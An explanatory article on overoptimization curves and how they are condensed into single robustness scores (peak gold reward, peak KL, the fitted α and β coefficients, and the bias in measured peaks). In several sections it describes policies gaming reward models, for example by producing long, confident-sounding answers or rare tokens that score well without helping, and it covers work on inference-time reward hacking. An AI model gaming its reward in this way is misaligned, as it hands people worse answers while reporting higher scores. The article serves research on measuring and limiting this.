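# Single-number robustness scores drawn from reward model overoptimization curves

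## What is an overoptimization curve, and why reduce it to one number?

Reward model overoptimization occurs when developers train a language model to earn a higher score from an automated grader, called a reward model, and past some point the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. An overoptimization curve plots the score and the true quality against the amount of optimization. Researchers draw these curves to learn how far they can optimize against a reward model before quality falls, and several of them condense each curve into one number, such as the highest quality on it or the amount of optimization at which quality peaks. The underlying problem is older than language models. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". OpenAI's explanatory post *Measuring Goodhart's law* applies it to machine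 learning, where developers often have to optimize something easy to measure in place of what matters, and have to avoid doing so too much.

### Two scores for one answer

The automated score comes from a reward model. Developers have no formula for a helpful answer, so they ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. They then adapt a language model to output a single number and train it so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. Training usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If response A scores r_A and response B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding five points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula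 uses only the difference.

The language model that developers then optimize is called the policy, and the same model before optimization is the base policy. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a set of RLHF Book lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), says that a policy can exploit these imperfections by producing long, confident-sounding answers that score well but help no more than before, or by repeating rare tokens that happen to trigger a high score. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the proxy reward itself.

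To see the true reward fall, an experimenter must measure it alongside the proxy reward at many points during optimization. Collecting human judgements at every point would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a fixed reward model larger than the ones under test. They treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth.

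Most later work has followed their setup. The gold model has 6 billion parameters (6B) and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. The proxies are smaller models of the same GPT-3 family, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experimenters dropped two still smaller ones that did little better than chance. The base policy, a 1.2B model in most experiments, writes pairs of responses to instruction prompts, and the gold model labels the response it scores higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The gold model thus takes the place of human labellers, and the experimenters can get its score for any response at any time.

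The gold reward is the truth only by definition, and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is the gap between their labels and actual human intent. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate with one another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still used this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with newer models: a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

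### Measuring the amount of optimization

The horizontal axis of the curve shows how far the policy has moved from the base policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, each response sampled from the optimized policy is assigned the logarithm of its probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over responses and then over prompts. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. OpenAI gives the example of a policy that samples from the base policy until a response lands in a chosen subset. Its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the base policy, so keeping only the best 1% of responses gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

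KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues write their results in terms of its square root, d.

### Making a curve with best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer. A larger n means more optimization.

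1. Draw a pool of N responses to each prompt from the base policy.
2. Score every response with the proxy and with the gold model.
3. Sort each prompt's responses by proxy score.
4. For every n of interest up to N, compute the average proxy reward and the average gold reward of the best-of-n answer.
5. Average over prompts, and plot both values at the KL divergence that belongs to n.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, gave a method for step 4 that avoids repeatedly drawing new responses for each n. It takes every possible subset of n responses from the pool of N, finds the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score in each, and averages these gold scores. The subsets don't need to be enumerated. The response ranked i-th from the bottom by proxy score is the best of a subset only when the other n − 1 members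 all rank below it, which happens in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the average of the gold scores weighted by these fractions. With a pool of four and n = 2, there are six subsets, and the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The estimator is unbiased, uses one pool of responses for every n, and needs only one gold score per response, however many proxies the experimenter compares. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the standard practice for best-of-n curves. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each, or a little over a million gold scores. The estimate is still weakest at the right-hand end of the curve. The top-ranked response carries a weight of n/N, where N is the pool size, so when n reaches N, the estimate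 for each prompt depends on a single response.

Step 5 uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy. To derive it, we rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. For a single draw from the base policy, u is uniform. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the winner's percentile is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winners. This equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so two proxies compared at the same n have the same position on the KL axis.

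The derivation assumes that the base policy never produces the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this guarantees accuracy only if every response is much rarer than one in two million. Paragraph-length answers should easily meet this condition, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) concludes that for language models the true value almost equals the formula. Prompts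 with one- or two-word answers presumably don't meet it, so the formula overstates their KL divergence and the plotted points lie too far to the right.

The smooth rise and fall of the gold score appears only in the mean over many prompts. Gao and colleagues list the winning answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12M-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the winner is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it is a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it is a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rises throughout, from −0.19 to 0.95.

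### Making a curve with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. To optimize harder, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO clips its objective to limit the size of each update. Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, though Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their main runs.

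Experimenters have to measure the KL divergence of a policy after RL, because no formula gives it. They do this at checkpoints during training, and the KL divergence, average proxy reward and average gold reward at each checkpoint give one position on the curve. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Checkpoints taken at even intervals therefore bunch up at the left of a KL axis, but are spaced roughly evenly on an axis of d, the square root of the KL divergence.

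In summarization and similar tasks, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats with RL before true quality began to fall. RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL value for one method is not equivalent to the same value for the other.

### Putting the rewards on a common scale

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable because each model's scores can have any average and any spread. Gao and colleagues standardize them in three ways.

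They first shift every reward model's scores so that the base policy averages zero. All curves then start at the origin, and their height measures the gain over the base policy. The centred curves therefore don't show that a larger policy starts from a higher gold reward.

They also divide gold scores by their standard deviation, so that a gain of 1 means one standard deviation of gold reward. Aouad and colleagues do much the same, with a fixed reference value for the deviation. Without this step, a peak of 1.3 under one gold model and 0.9 under another could differ only because the gold models use different units. The standard deviation still depends on which responses are used to compute it, so the same raw gain comes out smaller if the reference policy writes more varied answers.

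The third adjustment rescales the proxy's scores. The gold model's labels are hard, meaning the higher-scoring response wins every comparison, however small its lead. A proxy trained on these labels learns the wrong degree of confidence. Hard labels discard information about how close each comparison was. When Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels at random according to the gold model's probabilities, 33.6% of them differed from the hard labels. Gao and colleagues correct the proxy's confidence after the experiment. They multiply its scores by the factor that makes its predicted probabilities best fit soft labels, which are the gold model's probabilities that one response beats the other. The factor cannot change a best-of-n result because it leaves the order of the responses unchanged, and Gao and colleagues think it is unlikely to matter for RL.

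The scale of the proxy's rewards strongly affects some of the robustness scores one can read off the curve. Doubling every proxy reward leaves the policy, the gold curve and the position of its peak unchanged, but it makes the proxy curve twice as high and so changes the distance between the two curves. Any score based on that distance therefore depends on how the proxy is calibrated. The height of the gold peak depends only on the gold units. The KL divergence at the peak depends on neither scale, since shifting or stretching a curve vertically does not move its highest point sideways.

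### Four things to want from one number

One reward model's curve is easy to read, but many curves are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n for every combination of reward model size and data size, and plotted only the maximum gold score of each. Aouad and colleagues wanted a law relating performance to the number of training comparisons, which requires one value per reward model. Anyone ranking reward models, or testing a method meant to make them more robust, also needs one value per model.

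Which number to use depends on what the user is trying to decide. A developer who can check true quality during training and stop at the best moment needs the height of the gold reward peak, which shows how much there is to gain. One who must fix a KL budget in advance needs the KL at which the peak occurs, since that is how far the policy can be optimized before gold reward falls. One who can see only the proxy reward needs the vertical distance between the proxy and gold curves, which measures the proxy's error as a forecast of gold reward. One who expects to overshoot the peak needs the slope beyond it, which measures how quickly quality falls.

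A reward model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Suppose (the figures are invented) that optimizing against reward model A raises gold reward by 1.0 at a KL divergence of 4 nats, but leaves it below its starting level by the time the divergence reaches 8 nats. With reward model B, the gain peaks at only 0.8, at 9 nats, and then declines gently. A is the better choice with good monitoring, but it does harm with a budget of 8 nats and no monitoring. In a real experiment, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. The proxy can also overestimate the gain in gold reward when there is no peak. If the raw proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the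 same variance, then on average every two points of proxy gain bring one point of gold gain, indefinitely.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim and colleagues (2025) advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of overoptimization as a useful tool, not as the end goal.

Developers can already check a reward model quickly with one number, its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy gives none of the four quantities because it describes the reward model before any optimization. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), optimization moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and good prediction on the old distribution doesn't guarantee good prediction on the new one. In the setup of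 Gao and colleagues, the 10,000 held-out pairs contain 20,000 responses, of which only about 20 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompt, yet best-of-1,000 takes about 63% of its answers from that top thousandth. Accuracy also ignores the size of the scores, so a proxy whose predicted gain is double the true gain can be as accurate as a calibrated one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes. However, Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal validation loss, a finer-grained relative of accuracy, would hold up equally well under optimization, and they found some weak support for this. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had near-chance loss and brought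 almost no gold gain, so a held-out test can at least identify the useless ones.

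## What do the fitted curve coefficients say about a reward model?

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the measured points of overoptimization curves for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Each formula has two coefficients, α and β, so fitting it to a reward model's gold curve reduces the curve to a pair of numbers. β controls the decline and is lower for larger reward models, but it is a poor robustness score on its own. A reward model can have a low β because its gold curve peaks late or because the curve never rises much. Small errors in β also cause large errors in the predicted peak.

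### The two formulas and their peaks

Let R be the gold reward, as a gain over the base policy, and d the square root of the KL divergence. The formulas are:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. Both formulas give R = 0 at d = 0, which matches the convention that the base policy scores zero.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, gold reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400.

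For reinforcement learning, the curve's slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d* = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the formula equals β there, so the height is βd*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 standard deviations high, at d = 2.72 and a KL divergence of 7.4 nats.

Gao and colleagues also plotted the maximum best-of-n scores that their formula predicts for different reward models. The caption gives the maximum as α/2β, which is the position of the peak, not its height. The 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version has the same caption. Anyone calculating peak heights from published coefficients should use α²/4β, which equals the caption's expression only when α = 2. In the example above, the caption's expression gives 2.5, but the correct height is 1.25. This may be only a slip of notation in the caption, with the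 plotted points computed correctly.

The coefficients contain the same information as the height and position of the peak. Dividing d by d* to get x, and R by its peak height, turns every best-of-n curve into x(2 − x) and every reinforcement learning curve into x(1 − log x), whatever α and β were. Two reward models that follow the same formula therefore have the same curve, stretched by different amounts along the two axes.

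A best-of-n curve that follows the formula always returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance, which is four times the peak KL. A reinforcement learning curve that follows its formula does so at 2.72 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak KL. Under either formula, one reward model therefore can't collapse while another declines gently from the same peak. The invented reward model A in the earlier example can't follow either formula, because it peaks at 4 nats and is below its starting level at 8 nats. The best-of-n formula would keep it above that level until 16 nats.

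### How well the formulas fit

The best evidence is for the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and compared the new points with the formula's earlier prediction. They call this a true advance prediction, and it is, because the new data didn't exist when they fitted the formula. But the sixtyfold increase in n extended the range of d, the variable in the formula, by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

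The reinforcement learning formula had an easier test. In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues add that they chose the formula after seeing the entire data set. They then fitted α and β to the early part of each curve and checked the prediction on the rest. This tests whether the coefficients are stable along the curve, but they had already seen the points the formula had to predict when they chose it.

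The reinforcement learning formula also has a known defect at the left-hand end. Its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the first tiny step of training would improve gold reward at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin. They tried two alternatives whose slope there is simply α:

- d(α − β log(1 + d)) extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would help, but it adds a third coefficient.
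- d(α − βd^γ) also needs a third coefficient, γ, and the best fits gave it small values.

The rejected power law is still informative because it covers both formulas and the shapes between them. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n formula, and as γ shrinks towards zero it becomes the logarithmic one, since (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d. Within this range, a shape close to the logarithm fitted the reinforcement learning data best.

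In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the fitted gain in gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero and the KL divergence is exactly one nat. It can't be the initial rate of gain, as it is in the best-of-n formula, because the initial slope is infinite.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same logarithmic formula to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). The group trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

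Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the logarithmic formula fit this pattern, which Rafailov and colleagues found somewhat surprising. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, they also report that a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. Their result therefore supports d as the right horizontal axis but gives little evidence for choosing between the two formulas. That choice affects how to interpret the coefficients, since β is a different quantity in each formula. These values of α and β also can't be compared with those from a gold reward model, because win rates have different units from gold reward and an unoptimized model already wins some comparisons.

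The formulas describe only the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy scores but could not get a satisfactory fit. For best-of-n, the proxy curve looks linear in d but bends slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave much lower values of β for best-of-n, and the fits fell systematically below the real proxy scores at higher KL. Estimates of the gap between proxy and gold based on fitted curves will therefore tend to be too low at high KL, where the gap is widest.

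### How the coefficients change with size and data

When Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the reward model, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, while β fell as the reward models grew.

β works as a single score if the policy, the data and the optimizer are fixed and all reward models share one α, because β alone then determines the curve. Under these conditions, a lower β means a later peak, and also a higher one as long as β is smaller than α. Since β changes smoothly with reward model size, a developer can also predict the peak for a size nobody has trained yet. The prediction shouldn't go far beyond the measured sizes, though, because a β that falls steadily with the logarithm of size would reach zero at some finite size, and the peak would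 disappear.

A shared α also means that all the fitted reinforcement learning curves must cross at a KL divergence of one nat, where R = α for every reward model. Below one nat the order reverses, and the reward model with the higher β has the higher gold curve. At d = 0.5, with α = 1, the formula gives 0.67 for β = 0.5 and 0.66 for β = 0.45. The difference is tiny and falls where the formula probably fails anyway, so it is best to ignore it.

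Reward models trained on more comparisons had better gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues say that α and β depend less cleanly on data size than on reward model size. A researcher who compares reward models trained on different amounts of data needs both coefficients.

Part of the fall in β with size may come from larger proxies resembling this particular gold model more closely, which would not reduce overoptimization measured against human judgement. In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues warn that a synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy is half the size of the gold model.

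### Do α and β measure two kinds of failure?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the coefficients may have a meaning beyond fitting the curve. They base this interpretation on Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects, which separates failures caused by noise in the proxy from failures that appear only at extreme values.

With the noisy proxy described earlier, optimization selects partly for favorable noise, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never peaks. Since proxy scores grow roughly in a straight line with d, noise alone should give a straight gold line with a smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore read the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of selection for noise, so α has to be compared with the proxy's slope.

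Suppose that, for each prompt, proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution, and responses are chosen by best-of-n. The best of n standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Dividing each by the corresponding d gives 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33, so the proxy curve is almost exactly a straight line in d. If the correlation between proxy and gold is ρ, the gold curve is also nearly straight, with a slope of about 1.3ρ standard deviations. Under this assumption, β is close to zero, and α measures how well the proxy ranks the base policy's ordinary responses.

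Real gold curves bend downwards, so this kind of noise must not be the only cause. Gao and colleagues expect the other cause to be mostly the proxy's failure outside its training distribution. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so after extra words have stopped helping. In the first version of the paper, they attribute the β term mostly to such failures, and they interpret the fall in β as reward models get larger as a smooth improvement in robustness.

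This interpretation is speculative, and the team seems to have become more cautious about it. The ICML version of the paper by Gao and colleagues keeps the explanation of α but drops the explanation of β. When they announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that Goodhart effects have no reason to separate neatly into the terms of a formula. Gao and colleagues replied that at least part of the noise effect can be cleanly separated, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

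The reinforcement learning formula raises a further difficulty, because its α depends on the unit of KL divergence. Suppose a curve has α = 1 and β = 0.5 when KL divergence is measured in nats. Switching to bits makes every d 1.2 times larger, and the same curve then has an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.42. The slope of the proxy line shrinks by 17% but α shrinks by only 9%, because the change of unit moves part of the β term into α. The estimated amount of noise selection would then depend on the choice of unit, which can't be right for a property of the reward model. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, since α and the proxy's slope shrink by the same factor.

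Gao and colleagues use this interpretation to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. Suppose developers train the policy in k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, and each round covers a distance of d/k. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is d(α − β log d + β log k). Retraining therefore adds βd log k but does not reduce the losses in the α term. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would raise gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24.

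Taken literally, the equation implies that k rounds move the peak k times further out and make it k times higher, without limit, which isn't credible. The gain arises because the slope is infinite at the origin and every new round starts there again. The team says that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and it left testing the assumptions to later work.

### β as a robustness score

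Solving the peak formulas for β gives the peak height divided by the square of the peak distance for best-of-n, and the peak height divided by the peak distance for reinforcement learning. A lower peak or one at a greater distance therefore gives a smaller β.

If a lower β counts as more robust, a useless reward model can get an excellent score. Suppose that under best-of-n one reward model reaches a peak of 1.0 at d = 2, which gives a β of 0.25, and another reaches a peak of 0.4 at the same distance, which gives a β of 0.10. The reward model with the lower β gives only 40% of the other's gain at every d until both gains fall to zero. A reward model that carried no information would have a flat gold curve and a β of zero.

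Something similar happens in real data when the policy changes. For example, Gao and colleagues' 6B policy had a lower peak than their 1.2B policy at almost the same KL. Either formula then gives a lower β for the 6B policy, so the reward model would look more robust with that policy, which merely had less to gain.

Values of β from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning aren't comparable because their formulas give β different units. The best-of-n β is in standard deviations of gold reward per nat, and the reinforcement learning β is in standard deviations per square root of a nat.

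Even when α is fixed and the optimizer is the same, β is hard to interpret by eye, because the peak responds to it so unevenly. Take reinforcement learning with α = 1, and compare β = 0.5 with β = 0.45:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.45 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | 1.36 | 1.53 | +12% |
| Peak distance d* | 2.72 | 3.39 | +25% |
| Peak KL (nats) | 7.4 | 11.5 | +56% |

A 10% reduction in β is a modest improvement for a developer who stops optimizing at the peak, but a very large one for a developer who needs to know how far the policy can move in KL before gold reward starts to fall. The effect also grows as reward models get better. Under the RL formula with α = 1, cutting β by 10% from one third to 0.3 raises the peak height by 26% and nearly doubles the peak KL. Under the best-of-n formula, a 10% cut in β always raises the height by 11% and the peak KL by 23%.

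The same sensitivity applies to errors, and the fit alone could easily produce a 10% error in β, since the errors in α and β are strongly correlated. Over the measured range, an α that is slightly too high makes the curve rise too fast, and a β that is slightly too high pulls it back down, so the two errors nearly cancel. If the points are evenly spaced along d and have equal, independent noise, the correlation between the two errors is 0.97 in the best-of-n formula, however long the axis is. In the reinforcement learning formula, it depends on the length of the axis and is also 0.97 when the points extend to 25 nats.

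For example, one best-of-n curve might have α = 1 and β = 0.2, and another α = 1.05 and β = 0.22. Up to n = 1,000, they never differ by more than 0.03 standard deviations of gold reward, and their peak heights are within 0.3% of each other. An experimenter with slightly noisy gold scores couldn't tell them apart, even though their values of β differ by 10%. Variation between seeds adds to this uncertainty.

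Converting α and β into a peak height and a peak KL is more useful than reporting β. A fitted peak is less affected by noise in any single point than a peak read off the plot, because the fit uses every point. But if the measured curve is still rising where the data end, the fitted peak is an extrapolation, and a researcher who reports it should also state the range of KL measured.

### Curves with a different shape

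All of this assumes that gold reward rises and then falls, but on some curves it doesn't. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every response the wrong score but ranks responses exactly as the gold reward does, so a larger n can't systematically reduce gold reward.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out which shapes are possible for best-of-n and related sampling methods. They rank the base policy's responses by proxy score and ask how gold reward changes along the ranking. A larger n puts more weight on the top of the ranking, so the curve depends on what gold reward does there and at the bottom. They describe four cases:

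- Gold reward goes up at both ends of the ranking, and the curve rises steadily.
- It goes up at the bottom of the ranking and down at the top, which gives the familiar rise and fall.
- It goes down at both ends, and any optimization does harm from the start.
- It goes down at the bottom and up at the top, so the curve falls first and then rises. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking".

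They also state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. This seems too strong. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentile of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward of the best-of-n answer is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and rises to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The proof applies a result about sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The claim holds if gold reward rises and falls at most once along the proxy ranking, which may often be roughly true in practice. No two-coefficient formula would fit a curve with several turns.

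The coefficients can mislead badly for the other three shapes, because a fitting program will return values for α and β whatever the data look like. For the best-of-n formula, the results are as follows:

| Shape of the gold curve | Typical signs | What the peak formulas give |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, then fall | α > 0, β > 0 | The peak |
| Steady rise | α > 0, β near zero or negative | A peak far beyond the data, or at a negative d |
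| Immediate decline | α < 0, β > 0 | A positive height at a negative d |
| Decline, then rise | α < 0, β < 0 | The lowest point of the curve |

Immediate decline is the most dangerous case. With α = −0.4 and β = 0.1, the height formula α²/4β gives a gain of 0.4, although any optimization lowers the true reward, because squaring α removes its sign. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at zero, so for any positive β it rises at first and can't describe a curve that falls from the start at an increasing rate. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, it has a peak of 0.025 at a KL divergence of 0.002 nats, which is an artefact of the formula.

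A curve that declines and then rises has a negative β, so ranking reward models from lowest to highest β would put its model at the top. A curve that rises steadily and then levels off causes a milder problem. The best-of-n formula can't level off, so the fit will usually have a positive β and a peak near the end of the data, followed by a decline that nobody has observed.

These shapes do occur. Rafailov and colleagues found that their 1B model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the 6.9B model showed little or none under one of the three training methods. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on synthetic preferences, in some cases with 25% of the labels corrupted. They also allow for proxies that always conflict with the gold reward, in which case the base policy is best.

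Methods meant to prevent overoptimization are also likely to produce curves without a peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With ordinary reward models, performance rises and then falls as n increases. The paper's method penalizes unfamiliar responses by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each response's score, and performance then improves steadily with n. A β fitted to the ordinary scores would summarize an observed decline, while a β fitted to the penalized scores would depend mostly on how the formula extrapolates beyond the largest n tested.

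## What does the peak gold score measure?

The peak gold score is the largest gain in gold reward over the base policy on an overoptimization curve. It is the most a developer can gain from a reward model by stopping optimization at the peak.

Researchers compute the peak gold score in two ways. The measured peak is the highest average gold reward among the points they tested. The fitted peak is the maximum of a formula fitted to all the points, such as α²/4β for best-of-n. The measured peak requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it depends on which points were tested. If gold reward is still rising at the last point, the measured peak is only a lower bound. This tends to affect the best reward models most, because their gold reward peaks latest.

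Finding the right moment to stop optimizing is easy in a synthetic experiment. In real training, the gold reward is what people actually want, which *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as "inaccessible in practice". Developers can approximate it in some domains by running code against tests, checking answers to math problems, or paying people to rate samples from a few checkpoints. Otherwise they have to choose a KL budget in advance, and the peak gold score overstates the result they will get.

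The peak gold score only modestly overstates what developers get if they guess the right KL to within a factor of two, because the curve is fairly flat near its top. Under the best-of-n formula, a developer gets 91% of the peak gold score by stopping at half the peak KL and 83% by stopping at twice the peak KL. The reinforcement learning formula gives 95% and 92%. At four times the peak KL, the best-of-n gain is zero, but the reinforcement learning gain is still 61% of its peak.

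### Noise makes the measured peak too high

Each point on the curve is an average over a limited number of prompts and responses, so it lies somewhat above or below its true value. Taking the highest point favors points that noise has pushed up. Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the maximum of several unbiased estimates overestimates the true maximum on average, unless the options with the highest true value are certain to have the highest estimates.

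Suppose ten points have the same true height, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) gives the expected maximum of ten such errors as 0.487 times the square root of their total variance. The total variance is 10 × 0.02² = 0.004, so the measured peak is on average about 0.03 too high, or 1.54 standard errors. The same calculation gives a bias of 1.16 standard errors for five points and 2.25 for fifty, so an experimenter can raise a reward model's score slightly just by testing more points.

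Real curves rise and then fall, so only the points near the top are likely to have the highest measured score. For example, the formula for the best-of-n curve in the previous section that peaks at a gold reward of 1.25 at 6.25 nats stays within 0.02 of that peak between 4.8 and 7.9 nats. If n doubles from each point to the next, four or five points fall in that range.

The bias also differs between reward models, and this difference matters more for a ranking than the bias itself. A flat-topped curve has more points near its maximum than a sharply peaked one, so its bias is larger. A reward model tested on a quarter as many prompts has twice the standard error, and so twice the bias.

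Best-of-n points usually come from one pool of responses, so they share most of their noise and the bias is smaller. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for example, computes all its points from the same 256 samples per prompt. If a pool contains unusually good responses near the top of the proxy ranking, all the nearby points rise together, so picking the highest of them adds little bias.

The weights that each n gives to the ranked responses determine how much noise the points share. If gold scores at different ranks vary independently and by the same amount, and the pool is much larger than n, the errors at n and m have a correlation of √((2n−1)(2m−1))/(n+m−1). This is about 0.94 between n and 2n, and 0.57 between n and 10n. Using the same test prompts for every n should add more shared error. If every pair of the ten points in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.9, the bias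 would fall from 0.03 to 0.01.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect in a related problem, choosing the best of several model configurations or classifiers by test accuracy. For a fixed total number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items reduced the overstatement of the winner's accuracy by a median factor of 4.9, compared with giving each candidate its own items. Part of this reduction comes from testing each candidate on more items, not from correlation. With eight candidates and 64 items in total, each candidate gets 64 items if they share and 8 if they don't, which alone cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. Reinforcement learning curves probably fall between shared and separate items, since checkpoints usually share test prompts but generate their own responses.

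Noise can also create a peak where none exists. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n with Laplace-distributed proxy errors, for which they prove that gold reward never falls as n grows. Sampling noise still made some of the simulated curves peak before the largest n. They therefore accept a decline as real only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the last point is entirely above zero, after adjusting for having chosen the peak from the data.

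An experimenter can remove the upward bias by splitting the prompts:

1. Choose the best n on one half of the prompts.
2. Measure gold reward at that n on the other half.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

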